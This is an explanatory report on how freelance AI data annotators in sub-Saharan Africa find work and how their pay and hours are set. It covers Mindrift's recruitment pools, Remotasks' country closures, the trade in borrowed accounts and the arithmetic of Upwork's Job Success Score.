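# Freelance data annotators for AI in sub-Saharan Africa: how their pay, hours and work are decided

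## Data work for AI and the freelancers who do it

Data annotation is the work of adding labels, ratings, corrections or written examples to data so that developers can train or test an AI system on it. Many annotators are independent contractors who work from home on their own computers and are paid through a website, by the task or by the hour. Nobody knows how many of these freelancers live in sub-Saharan Africa, and most of the research on them comes from Kenya. The AI developers who use their work are mainly in North America and Europe and seldom deal with them directly. One or more intermediary companies largely decide who may work, how much work each person gets and what it pays.

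### What annotators do

In image labelling, a worker might outline every pedestrian in a street photograph so that a self-driving car's software can learn to recognise them. Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi told AFP's Rojas in October 2025, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that workers also zoom into crime-scene photographs and trace the wounds of the dead for an AI system meant to write autopsy reports.

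To transcribe speech, a worker listens to a recording, such as someone asking a phone for the weather, and types out the words. The worker may also note the speaker's tone, mood, gender and approximate age. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, describe this as a typical step in building voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. To rate a chatbot, a worker reads a question and two of the chatbot's answers, marks the better one and explains the choice. The developer then trains the model to give the kind of answer people preferred.

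AI models can now do much of this labelling cheaply, but developers still pay people for it in 2026, partly because they need human labels to check the models against. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test from the chipmaker NVIDIA for AI agents that operate a computer, 25 annotators and reviewers from five countries judged, step by step, what an agent was trying to do and whether it was making progress. They spent more than 5,000 hours producing 67,264 labels. The researchers then gave AI models the same job. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, cost about $250 for the entire set and almost matched the humans at recognising which subgoal a step was aimed at (97.0 against 98.4 out of 100), but it scored 61.9 against 91.6 at judging whether the subgoal was possible at all. The researchers needed the human labels to learn which of the model's judgements to trust.

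Developers also buy knowledge that their models lack. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of how YouTube commenters in India, Kenya and Nigeria talk about gender, relied on three nationals of each country as annotators. The Kenyan team's languages included Swahili, Kikuyu, Kamba, Luo and Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English. Rojas reports growing demand for specialists in mathematics, chemistry and less common languages.

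Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, argue that developers increasingly create data solely to train models, where they once collected what already existed. Some of this data comes from other AI systems, which spares developers some human work. About 40% of the text used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 model was produced this way. Other data requires work from people who would otherwise have had nothing to do with AI, such as the 923 participants who recorded 3,670 hours of video from their own point of view for the Ego4D collection.

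### Three routes to the work

On a freelance marketplace such as Upwork, clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them. An annotation platform, such as Outlier, Mindrift, Toloka or Appen, screens workers, admits them to a pool and sends them tasks from AI developers. An outsourcing firm such as Sama, which has worked for Meta from Nairobi, employs annotators on contracts, often in an office, and sells the finished work to clients. Which of these three routes a worker takes usually determines whether the law treats them as an employee or as self-employed. It also affects how their work is managed. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out that human managers run outsourcing firms, while platforms leave much of the management to software.

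The categories overlap. According to Tubaro and colleagues, Appen and Clickworker began as self-service marketplaces and now also train and supervise teams for particular clients. Workers also move between routes. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) profiles Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data in Kenya for eight years, mainly for outsourcing firms. Other Kenyans hold accounts on several platforms at once.

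Suppose a developer needs ten thousand Swahili voice clips transcribed and orders them from an annotation platform. The developer writes the instructions and negotiates a price for the batch with the company that runs the platform. That company splits the batch into small tasks and separately sets the pay it offers workers, per clip or per hour. Workers can accept or decline a task but have little chance to bargain. After a worker transcribes a clip, a reviewer accepts the transcript, corrects it or sends it back. The platform delivers the accepted transcripts, the developer tests a sample, and the platform keeps the difference between what it received and what it paid out.

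Developers can set minimum pay for the workers their subcontractors hire. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its subcontractors to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. If a developer sets no minimum, the platform decides the worker's rate. Scale AI, the American company behind Outlier, says its pay matches or exceeds the minimum wage in each country where it operates.

The same ten thousand clips would be priced differently on the other routes. On Upwork, the client would state a budget, freelancers would name a price in their bids, and Upwork would take a fee. An outsourcing firm would agree a contract price with the developer and pay its transcribers a wage it had set. Freelancers on a marketplace therefore have the most formal say over the price, though those competing with hundreds of other bidders may gain little from it.

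Real chains can be much longer. Tubaro and colleagues traced one job in which a worker in France checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The client, a technology company in the United States, had hired a Chinese platform, which posted the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor, while a contractor in Italy managed the work from day to day. Each intermediary keeps part of what the client pays. Workers rarely learn the original price, and non-disclosure agreements often bar them from discussing the job.

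A single pay figure can mean different things. The advertised rate is the pay per hour or per task that a platform or client states before the work starts. Unpaid time is time the job requires but doesn't pay for, such as searching for tasks, waiting for them, sitting tests, training, bidding and disputing rejections. Joan Kinyua, a former labeller who now heads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told WageIndicator about sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would arrive. Effective hourly pay is what a worker receives after rejected work, fees and costs, divided by all paid and unpaid hours, so a platform's high advertised rate and a worker's report of low pay can both be accurate.

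### The companies at work in Africa

Pidoux and colleagues drew the first map of these companies across the continent, in a project that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. The map covers both annotators and content moderators, who screen social media posts for harmful material. The team included Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, two Kenyans who had worked for outsourcing firms and later organised workers through the African Content Moderators Union. Union members first listed the companies they had worked for or knew of. The researchers then searched company websites for headquarters, offices, staff numbers and clients, and plotted the links between them.

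The map's makers found 17 firms, but only ten of them currently operate in Africa. Those ten have a presence in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Six of the 17 firms have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre described an earlier version of the map that had 39 countries. The makers acknowledge that the map is strongest on East and West Africa, because the search began from what union members knew. The map is also weak evidence of how much work a firm does in a country, since a firm may list a country on its website and have very few annotators there.

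The staff numbers need even more caution. The map's data list 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, which cannot be right because it is about twice the 1.5 million people The Star (2026) counts in Kenya's entire gig economy, including drivers and couriers. The figures of 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya look like the worldwide headcounts of their parent groups. With entries like these, the column's total is meaningless.

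The map shows freelancers less well than any other group. It includes Toloka and Sigma AI, which use remote workers and have no local offices, but it gives no Africa-specific staff numbers for this kind of work. It leaves out freelance marketplaces. In a questionnaire by the same team, Upwork and the annotation platform Remotasks appeared only among the answers under "Other". Of the 81 respondents, 78 were content moderators and three did only data labelling, so the results mostly describe employees of outsourcing firms.

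### Madagascar and the French-speaking supply chain

The mix of routes differs from country to country, partly because of language. Tubaro and colleagues first studied data workers in France and noticed that French technology companies were also sending work to poorer French-speaking countries. They then studied Madagascar, a former French colony where about a quarter of the population speaks French. Between 2020 and 2022 they collected 294 questionnaires from workers there, interviewed 215 people, 180 of them workers, and observed four data companies in the capital, Antananarivo.

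They met few people who worked alone from home through an online marketplace, because an internet connection cost too much. Most of the work went through small and medium-sized local companies, which often had an office and took orders from mainly French clients. Many of these companies belonged to an industry that had run call centres for overseas businesses since the 1990s. Their staff were typically recent graduates with good French, mostly men, who had employment contracts, computers and colleagues in the same room. Pay was steadier than on a marketplace and similar to that in other local outsourcing jobs. But contracts were often short, wages came late and lagged behind inflation, and the suburban offices were crowded.

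The kind of task also mattered, because clients who hand over confidential material, or who want a long project done to a fixed standard, prefer a company they know to an anonymous crowd. Some of the Malagasy companies updated maps for military use. In one case, workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo watched feeds from "smart" cameras in French shops and reported suspected shoplifters, work that the shops' software was supposedly doing.

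In Madagascar, freelancers with a good reputation on an international marketplace won more tasks than they could do and passed the rest to relatives and friends, in a living room or a cybercafé. Platform records would not show this, because several people could be working through one account.

Madagascar and English-speaking Africa both have outsourcing firms, but the researchers found far fewer independent freelancers in Madagascar. Language may not be the only reason, since the price of internet access and the older call-centre trade could also contribute. The evidence also comes from a single island, and most of the fieldwork predates the boom in chatbot training. Still, English clearly matters for freelancers. When the World Bank surveyed online gig workers in 2022, it also offered the questions in Swahili and Hausa, but 99% of those in Kenya and 96% of those in Nigeria answered in English.

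### How many annotators there are, and who they are

That survey comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, which also gives the most ambitious estimate of the online workforce, between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide. The estimate covers all online gig workers, including logo designers, bookkeepers, translators and programmers. Annotators make up an unknown share of the total.

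The lower figure comes from counting accounts. About 60% of platforms had a public number of registered workers, and the researchers estimated the rest from web traffic using a statistical model. They then divided the total by 1.83, because people tend to register on more than one platform. For the upper figure, they surveyed internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries and counted anyone who had done a short online job in the past year. Only 956 of the 7,015 people who completed the survey had done one. Extrapolating from the results for Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa gives about 21.7 million online gig workers in sub-Saharan Africa. This is probably too high. When the World Bank checked the method against official labour-force data for Vietnam and the Philippines, its own estimates were more than four times larger than the official ones once it included people who do gig work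 only on the side.

Counts of particular groups are far smaller. *Africa's Digital Workers are Rewiring the Old Geographies of Labour*, a summary of an article in The Economist, cites an estimate by Mohammad Amir Anwar and colleagues of 120,000 African freelancers of all kinds on Upwork in 2019, most of whom did not seem to be earning anything. The Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members in June 2026, though its vice-president, Kanyugi, told WageIndicator that it had met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. If he is right, its members are a small fraction of Kenya's annotators.

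Freelance data annotators are hard to count. Labour-force surveys seldom ask about gig work and tend to record it as self-employment. Platforms treat their worker numbers as commercial secrets. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists overlapping names for these workers, including raters, labellers, crowdworkers and online freelancers. In some African call centres, the contracts of people who label data describe them as "customer service representative". Companies themselves may not know how many workers they have. In remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the sociologist Antonio Casilli recalled interviewing staff of large firms who could not give a number.

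Evidence on annotators' backgrounds comes from small samples. The 57 Kenyans who answered the survey by WageIndicator and the Data Labelers Association, some from platforms and some from outsourcing firms, were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. They volunteered during a wave of layoffs, so they may not be typical. A larger survey outside the region, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), shows a similar pattern, with 74% of data workers between 18 and 34 and 60% holding a science or technical degree.

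The only figures for the whole region cover online gig workers of all kinds. In the World Bank's survey, about half of them were under 25, compared with about 15% of informal workers. Among the region's gig workers, 42% lived in their country's capital and another 41% in one of its ten next-largest cities, whereas most gig workers in the survey as a whole lived in smaller towns. Where annotators live also depends on the platforms. Okeke (2026) reports that the most valuable platforms shut Nigerians out, and some African freelancers use false names and virtual private networks to appear to be in another country, so even the platforms' own location records are unreliable.

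## How workers are admitted and tasks are shared out

Annotation platforms usually put workers through several unpaid stages, in an order that varies by company, before offering them a task. Mindrift, a Toloka subsidiary that recruits people to write, rate and correct chatbot answers, has described its procedure in unusual detail, partly because many workers asked why they had no tasks.

### From application to first task

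Many workers first hear of a platform through a job advertisement or from someone who already works there. Mindrift advertises on LinkedIn and lets its workers recommend people through a personal link. It told the journalists Marché Arends and Kathryn Cleary that referrers earn a fee only once the newcomer has passed the checks, joined a project and delivered work, and that referrals have no effect on selection (*Fuelling the AGI Hype*, Pulitzer Center, 2025). The journalists noticed, though, that the personal link opened a different form from the usual one, which asks for a CV and a language level.

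Mindrift compares each CV with its current and expected projects. If an applicant seems to fit one, it invites them to take tests. Mindrift's *Show off your skills* lists multiple-choice exams, coding exercises and interviews, some of them conducted by software. The company doesn't pay applicants for the time these take. It generally allows one attempt, and it tells applicants whether they passed but not which answers were wrong.

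Outlier's general onboarding usually takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and includes skill tests and an identity check. Each project then adds its own training. Outlier also checks applicants' profiles against LinkedIn, looks for evidence of technical skill on the code-sharing site GitHub or on Google Scholar, and tests people on video. The online checks probably favour applicants whose careers are documented on the web.

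Under Outlier's *Working Location Policy* (2024), which covers its generative AI projects, the company may ask for a government ID and then assigns each worker a "Primary Country", the only country from which they may use the platform. Outlier may pause the account of anyone who tries to work elsewhere. A Ugandan who moves to Nairobi would need a Kenyan government ID to change their Primary Country.

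Applicants who pass every stage may still not get work. According to Mindrift's *What happens between my application and the first task?*, people whose skills match a live project usually move quickly to onboarding, where they read the guidelines and train for the tasks. Everyone else goes into a "talent pool", a reserve of approved people for projects that have not started yet. Some of those projects are still under negotiation, and clients delay or cancel others. Workers also join the company's server on Discord, a group-chat service, to get announcements and ask questions.

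Mindrift has since opened a second route for simple tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects, transcribing short clips or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Anyone with a computer can register in minutes, without a CV or a test, and start on whatever is available. These tasks pay less than specialised projects. Applicants don't have to wait for a decision, but more people can compete for each task.

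### How tasks reach the dashboard

The tasks a worker sees on the dashboard depend on decisions a client made weeks earlier. When a client asks for data, Mindrift first estimates how many people the project will need and checks who is available. An email at this planning stage doesn't guarantee a worker a place. The company then designs the workflow, writes guidelines, trains workers and may run a pilot. It delivers the finished data in batches. After training its model on a batch, the client may order more, change the task or stop.

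Mindrift's *It's not a job, it's a gig* gives typical durations for the stages of a project. Scoping takes about two weeks, and recruitment and onboarding take one or two more. A pilot runs for one to two months, after which the client pauses to evaluate the results. If the client approves them, full production may last three to six months, though the company says timelines are getting shorter. Even on a successful project, a worker may have a few busy weeks followed by a gap of unknown length. Kamil, an editor quoted by the company, sometimes worked 50 or 60 hours a week on several projects at once and at other times had no work.

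Within an active project, Mindrift often releases tasks in batches, and workers who hear of a batch early tend to claim tasks before others log in. A batch of 2,000 ten-minute tasks contains about 333 hours of work, which would give 100 people a little over three hours each if they split it equally, but 1,000 people only 20 minutes each. In practice, the work is not split equally. Tasneem, a South African worker whose name Arends and Cleary changed, said that when a project called Elephant was announced, workers had to reply with an elephant emoji to show interest, and those who were slow missed out. She said that she mostly saw the same few names getting tasks.

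Platforms can also ration work among people they have already accepted. EBIT Center, a partner of Outlier, tells newcomers that they may reach a cap on their hours and get no more tasks until reviewers have checked their work and lifted the cap. It says a queue may also be empty because the worker failed an ID check or an exam, or because the client hasn't yet uploaded more material. Alignerr, another annotation platform, tells people who have just finished signing up that it is "completely normal" to see no projects.

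Workers can find it hard to tell why their dashboard is empty. Mindrift says that a quiet period usually reflects clients' schedules and is neither a penalty nor a sign of a closed account. But on the same page it warns that poor work and repeated rejections can reduce the projects available to someone. In Mindrift's *4 things we wish more AI trainers knew* (2025), Simon, a senior reviewer, gives another reason: the company sometimes attracts many people to a project and then finds fewer tasks than it expected. He also acknowledges that automated systems make some decisions to remove workers.

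A project closes when the client has enough data. Workers who have qualified only for that project then have no work until another suits them, so Mindrift advises them to qualify for several. This is sensible for an individual, but it means taking more unpaid tests and can't increase the total amount of work.

### The Mindrift investigation

Arends and Cleary began their investigation in 2024, when Mindrift was advertising hundreds of roles a day on LinkedIn but people inside the platform told them there was little or no work. Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan media house, published their findings in August 2025 with the Pulitzer Center's support.

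GIJN's *Analyzing Job Posting Data to Investigate the African Labor Behind AGI Hype* describes how reporters collected job advertisements. They first copied them from LinkedIn, which sent them warnings. They then found that LinkedIn's "apply" button led to Workable, the recruitment software that hosted the original postings, and collected the data there once a day. Each posting had a title, location, description, list of requirements and job number. The Pulitzer Center's data team checked the final analysis.

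Between 16 March and 19 July 2025, Mindrift published more than 5,770 job postings in 62 countries. The United States had 10% of them, and South Africa had the third-highest number. The postings had only 238 distinct titles, and some of these titles had identical descriptions and requirements, such as "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor" and "Freelance English Proofreader – AI Tutor". When the journalists grouped postings with matching text, they counted 144 underlying roles. They also saw Mindrift remove roles and repost them, sometimes unchanged.

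Mindrift said it takes freelancers worldwide and posts in each region so that people there can apply. This could explain at least some of the repetition, since the 144 roles were posted an average of about 40 times each, which is less than once per country. The repetition alone therefore doesn't show that the company was inflating its demand for workers. Geography is a weaker explanation for why unchanged roles were removed and reposted, though recruiters also repost advertisements to keep them visible. Someone using LinkedIn in Johannesburg would still have seen far more apparent openings than there were kinds of work.

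South Africa's high rank shows that Mindrift was looking for workers there, but not how many South Africans applied, were admitted or received tasks. Mindrift could have admitted many people or none through any one advertisement. The postings don't measure pay either. The journalists collected the data only once a day, so they drew no conclusions from how long individual postings stayed up.

They learned about conditions on the platform from workers, most of whom spoke anonymously. Many had waited weeks or months for a first task. A Nigerian they call Blessing joined in January 2024, spent nearly three months on tests and assessments, and waited another month before receiving any work. On 7 July 2025, Mindrift announced that its Discord server had reached 10,000 members. Tasneem saw this as bad news because she was sure there wasn't enough work for that many people. The server's membership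 is only a rough guide to the size of the workforce, since it may include people who have stopped working or never started. The company has since said its community has more than 20,000 trainers. Mindrift completed over 200 projects in 2025, but nobody can calculate the typical worker's share without knowing how many people worked on each project.

The company's own survey supports the workers' accounts of waiting. Of more than 200 freelancers from its Discord community who answered, 88% had been through periods without work, and 57% said these sometimes lasted a few months. Respondents could be anywhere in the world and chose to take part, so the survey doesn't show how common such gaps are among African workers. Some respondents welcomed the breaks. One, a parent who also lectures at a university, used them for her family and her teaching, but the same gap would be harder for someone with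 no other income.

#### Labour hedging

Arends and Cleary describe a strategy they call "labour hedging", in which a company recruits far more people than it has work for and presents the pool as proof that it can take on a large contract at short notice. The idle workers cost the company very little because it pays only for accepted tasks. Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told them that data workers' cooperatives had failed to attract clients because their pools were too small. Kanyugi, who has trained recruits for several platforms, said that recruiting is cheaper for the companies than paying people for work.

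Casilli suggested that the advertisements are also aimed at investors, who use LinkedIn too and may take mass recruitment as a sign of growth. In *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, the journalists Arends and Cleary (2026) go further, arguing that companies recruit heavily, knowing that there is too little work, to create an illusion of scale and keep money flowing into AI.

Mindrift denies that it is hiring. It calls its openings opportunities or gigs, says it cannot guarantee tasks and advises people not to rely on it as their only income. Its spokesperson told the journalists that some people start work immediately while others wait for new projects, and that the company needs a large pool because most contributors work only a few hours a week. Its February 2025 blog post gives the example of a client that asks for 50 cybersecurity experts. Mindrift wants to have found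 and vetted them before the request comes, even if the project has no launch date. In a later post, Mindrift says it opens opportunities only when there is a "real need", which can include preparing for a future project.

Mindrift's own statements show that it keeps a reserve of unpaid people so that it can respond quickly to clients, and Dinika's remark about cooperatives suggests that the size of the reserve helps to win contracts. The claim about investors has weaker support, because it rests on the opinions of researchers such as Casilli, and the investigation cites no investor or client whose decision depended on the advertisements. A company that faced sudden requests for rare skills would also build a large pool and leave many people idle, even if it did not want to impress anyone. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing Mindrift's internal forecasts of demand with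 the number of people it admitted.

Whatever the motive, workers bear the cost of the idle time, which the advertisements did not mention. The practice is not confined to one firm. Arends and Cleary counted more than 42,000 Outlier advertisements on LinkedIn on 2 May 2025 and over 5,000 from DataAnnotation on 24 July. These single-day counts are even weaker evidence of actual hiring than the Mindrift data.

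Pulitzer Center's *How We Investigated AI Hype To Serve and Empower African Audiences* (2025) reports that the journalists found no evidence that platforms were using the unpaid application tests as free training data, a more serious suspicion that they investigated for eight months before dropping it. They later learned that the tests are standardised. Mindrift says it never uses them to train models.

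### Bidding on Upwork

Freelancers on Upwork spend their unpaid time searching postings and writing proposals, because the platform has no pool where they can wait for tasks. Clients rely heavily on past ratings when choosing a freelancer, so the first contract is the hardest to win.

Freelancers bidding for a job can see more of the competition than workers on an annotation platform can. The Upwork listing for *AI Taskers & Annotation on Outlier (Scale AI)*, a one-off job from a client in Brazil, showed that the price was $5, that between five and ten people had sent proposals and that the client was already interviewing three of them. It also showed that the client had made 102 hires and spent $15,000 on the site. A Mindrift worker with an empty dashboard has no similar information about how many others are waiting.

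Competition on these marketplaces was severe well before the chatbot boom. Writing in The Conversation about their book *The Digital Continent*, Mohammad Amir Anwar and Mark Graham estimated that fewer than 6% of Africans registered on Upwork had ever earned a dollar there. The figure was 3.1% in Ghana and 2.7% in Uganda. Their five-year study covered call-centre workers and online freelancers in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Freelancers told them that some clients refused to give contracts to Africans and others preferred cheaper workers in India and the Philippines.

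Creating a profile on Upwork is free, so the registered total includes people who signed up once and never sent a bid. The share of serious bidders who earned something must have been higher than 6%, though nobody knows by how much. The estimates also cover freelancers of every kind, including writers and virtual assistants, and give no separate figure for data annotation.

*The polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2021) measured completed work instead of registrations, using data on 1.8 million jobs on one large online marketplace from 2013 to 2020. Freelancers in ten countries, none of them African, did more than two-thirds of the jobs. In 2020, only 15% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa reached ten jobs per million inhabitants, compared with almost every country in Europe and North America. Kenya was an exception, with 34 per million, close to the 37 in the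 United States. With a population of roughly 50 million, Kenya therefore had only about 1,700 jobs that year.

Neither source shows how much of the gap came from too little demand and how much from obstacles newcomers could overcome with help. A randomised trial now under way may answer part of this question. According to AEA RCT Registry (2025), a public register of economics experiments, the researchers plan to randomly assign 1,000 skilled young professionals from sub-Saharan Africa to four groups of 250. One group will get individual mentoring from experienced African freelancers. Another will get credits, which freelancers need to submit applications and would otherwise have to buy. The third will get both, and the fourth neither.

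The main outcomes are whether a participant wins at least one contract in the first three months and how much they earn in that time. The researchers will cap the highest 1% of earnings so that a few very high earners don't distort the averages. They will also track bidding strategy, client ratings and the use of other platforms, and compare results for women and men. The original plan had two groups of 500 and would have ended in September 2026. In July 2026 the researchers changed the design, and the intervention now runs until 31 March 2027, so there are no final results yet.

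Comparing the four groups can help show why newcomers fail to win contracts. If credits alone raise the number of contracts, many newcomers could not afford enough bids. If mentoring works and credits don't, the problem was how people presented themselves or chose jobs. If neither helps, weak demand or discrimination by clients becomes a more likely explanation. The group without help will also provide a recent success rate for people who have passed a basic screening and intend to work, which Anwar and Graham's estimates could not.

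The trial can only detect fairly large effects. If 6% of the group without help won a contract, a standard calculation suggests that the rate in another group of 250 would have to reach about 13 or 14% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting a difference. It also cannot show whether mentoring increases the total amount of work for Africans, because a mentored freelancer in Accra may win a contract that would otherwise have gone to someone in Lagos. The participants are general freelancers, so the results will apply to annotators only indirectly.

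### Access by country

A platform can also exclude an entire country, whatever its workers' skills. Remotasks, which Scale AI runs alongside Outlier, did this to Kenya in March 2024. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email telling Kenyan workers that operations in their location would end on 8 March. The website blocked Kenyans who tried to open it. According to CBS News, Kinyua and Kanyugi both used to work for Remotasks.

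Remotasks also closed in Nigeria and Pakistan and stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including Thailand, according to Gold's Computerworld report, which drew on a Rest of World investigation. Many people learned of the closure only when they tried to log in. A spokesperson blamed an administrative error for the lack of notice and said that the closures were part of "enhanced security protocols". Workers could not tell from this explanation what the security problem was or whether they had contributed to it.

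Some workers lost money as well as access. Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that documents data workers' conditions, describes Kenyans who couldn't withdraw their earnings. AirTM, the digital wallet that held the money, then froze their accounts over claims that they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the funds to Remotasks. The platform permanently closed the workers' Remotasks accounts on 9 March. The workers maintain that they earned the money legitimately.

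In May 2026, Okeke found that Outlier's app rejected Nigerian phone numbers at registration, before applicants could take a test. DataAnnotation advertises general work at $20 an hour or more but recruits mainly in the United States. Telus Digital offers roles in Nigeria, but workers there told Okeke that its better projects rarely reach accounts registered in the country. He also reports limited Yoruba and Hausa work through Outlier but does not explain how this fits with the rejected phone numbers. Speakers of these languages abroad could be doing some of it.

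Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, lists 36 countries where it accepts participants, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Other companies seek African workers, often for their languages. Perle's posting *Expert Audio Transcriber, Swahili* is open to residents of Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Applicants take an automated interview of about 25 minutes, which the company promises to review within a day. Another posting, *Swahili Language Specialist*, is open to applicants worldwide. For general annotation, HumanSignal accepts residents of 24 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, Tanzania and Rwanda, according to its posting, which is reproduced in RemoteFirst Asia's *Data Annotation Contributor International*.

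These advertisements show that a worker's options depend heavily on nationality and language, though workers in an eligible country may still get very few tasks. A Kenyan who speaks Swahili can apply for work that isn't open to an equally qualified Zambian who doesn't, and a Nigerian may be eligible for general annotation on one platform but unable to register on another.

### Borrowed accounts

Platforms accept workers from only some countries and generally pay more in richer ones, which has created a trade in accounts. An account in the name of someone in Canada or Spain can be worth a lot to a worker in Nairobi, who either buys it or does the tasks for its owner in return for a share of the pay.

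Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* entered the market for annotation accounts under false names, mainly through Facebook and WhatsApp groups, including a WhatsApp group with about 1,000 members. When they advertised for people to work on an Outlier account in return for 40% of its earnings, seven people replied, six of them from Kenya. The reporters suggest that so many were Kenyan because Remotasks had trained a large workforce in Kenya and then left. One of the seven said the Canadian owner of the account he was already working on gave him 50%.

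If the worker's share is 40%, an account that pays $35 an hour would earn the worker $14 and the owner $21. That $14 could still be more than the worker would earn through an account in their home country, which explains why people accept. But the money goes to the owner first, and the worker has to trust a stranger to pass it on.

Buyers face a greater risk. The reporters agreed to pay $70 for an account that supposedly earned $35 an hour. After they paid, the seller demanded another $30, which they sent, and then $50, which they refused. They never received the account. Another contact told them that Outlier had blocked 40 of the accounts he was managing. When an account closes, the people working on it lose their income and can't easily appeal, because they never officially had the job.

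Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it uses several layers of fraud detection, investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. It did not directly answer when asked whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. Nobody has measured the size of the trade. The reporters spoke to a small number of people who were advertising themselves, some of whom had reason to exaggerate.

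Borrowed accounts hide where workers live and also distort the evidence on pay. If a graduate in Nairobi works through an account registered to a mathematician in Italy, the platform's records overstate what the graduate receives.

### Informal recruitment

Some recruitment happens without public advertisements. Kanyugi told Arends and Cleary that one of his former platforms had more than 100 trainers in Kenya, each of whom had to find 100 people a week for a training "boot camp". That is more than 10,000 recruits a week, or over half a million a year, so the pace can't have lasted long unless many people signed up repeatedly. By his account, most recruits earned nothing for the work they did in their first month, and only about 10 of every 100 stayed. Kinyua, however, remembers about 30 of every 100 trainees getting the chance to work. Both figures are recollections and may describe different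 companies.

In another example, a Brazilian client posted a $5 job on Upwork asking for help with tasks from Outlier. A freelancer who took it would have been annotating for an American platform without having an account there or any direct claim on its pay.

Kenyans also do this kind of work for Chinese companies. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China’s AI Models*, a Rest of World article (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025), describes a worker named Ken in Nairobi, who is up at three in the morning replaying short videos to decide whether each is in slow motion. If people get such work through personal contacts, they won't appear in a count of LinkedIn postings or a platform's list of accounts.

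## Ratings, job-success scores and account suspension

After winning a first job or passing a platform's tests, freelancers depend on the record they build. Upwork turns clients' feedback into a percentage that anyone hiring can see. Annotation platforms use internal scores to grant or withdraw tasks, but outsiders know much less about how these scores work. Both kinds of company can also close an account, which cuts the worker off from new jobs and sometimes from money already earned.

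### Upwork's Job Success Score

The Job Success Score appears on a freelancer's profile and summarises how past contracts turned out. In its basic form, the score is the number of successful outcomes minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total number of outcomes, according to Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated*. Upwork calculates the score daily over the past 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the highest of the three results. A freelancer first gets a score after two projects with two different clients within 24 months. Before December 2023 the minimum was four projects, according to Upwork's *Job Success Score Update* (2023).

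A contract usually counts toward a freelancer's job-success score on Upwork only if the client leaves feedback. But if a client is still paying more than 90 days after the first payment, Upwork treats the job as successful even without feedback. Each 90-day period with a payment then counts as an extra job, up to a weight of eight. Better-paid jobs also weigh more, whether they went well or badly. Upwork leaves out contracts whose last payment was more than 24 months ago, and it ignores feedback from clients who broke its rules or whom it has flagged as difficult to work with. Low-value jobs can drop out of the calculation when a freelancer completes a more valuable one.

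These rules suit freelancers with a few lasting clients better than those who label one small batch after another. A batch that takes a weekend never reaches the 90-day mark, so it counts only if the client leaves a rating.

At the end of a contract, the client gives one to five stars and can add a written comment. Upwork keeps each side's review hidden until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, so that neither can retaliate for what the other wrote. Clients used to give a second, private rating from 0 to 10 for how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, which also affected the job-success score. Upwork no longer collects or counts these ratings because freelancers and clients found them confusing, according to its *How to view and share your feedback from clients*. A client can still send a private note, but only the freelancer sees it and it doesn't affect the score.

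Some feedback counts toward a freelancer's job-success score without appearing on their profile. Upwork doesn't display contracts with its large "Enterprise" clients, for example, but includes them in the score. Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* explains that if a freelancer refunds a client in full, the client's written review disappears from the profile, but the feedback still counts toward the score.

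#### One bad job out of five, and out of fifty

Under the basic formula, one negative job lowers a newcomer's score much more than an established freelancer's. Suppose that every job has the same weight, every client leaves feedback and all the jobs fall within the same period. A freelancer with four successful jobs and one negative one has a score of (4 − 1) / 5, or 60%. With 49 successful jobs and one negative one, the score is (49 − 1) / 50, or 96%. These figures are simplified, since Upwork's real calculation gives jobs different weights.

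| Jobs counted | Score after one negative outcome | Score after two negative outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |
| 20 | 90% | 80% |
| 50 | 96% | 92% |

A bad job lowers the score by more than that job's share of the total, because Upwork doesn't count it as a success and also subtracts it from the successes. The freelancer with one bad job out of five would need 15 more successes in a row to get back to 90%. In 2023, Upwork lowered the minimum number of outcomes needed for a score, which made the problem worse for some people. A freelancer with one good and one bad outcome would have had no score under the old rule, but now gets a score of zero.

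A long-term client can reduce the effect of a bad outcome on the score. If one of the five jobs ran for two years and counted as eight successes, the same bad outcome would leave the freelancer with (11 − 1) / 12, or 83%. Steady work also helps, because a bad contract drops out of the six-month calculation well before the 24-month one. A freelancer who keeps winning jobs can soon have a clean recent period for Upwork to display, but one who finds no work after a bad review has no newer results to replace it.

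#### What a score brings

Upwork calls a score of 90% or more excellent and warns that freelancers below 79% may struggle to win new projects. In the example, the newcomer falls well below 79% and the experienced freelancer stays above 90%. According to Upwork's *What is a Job Success Score*, the site's search algorithm also ranks freelancers with high scores higher. A newcomer with 60% therefore has to win 15 good contracts while fewer clients see their profile.

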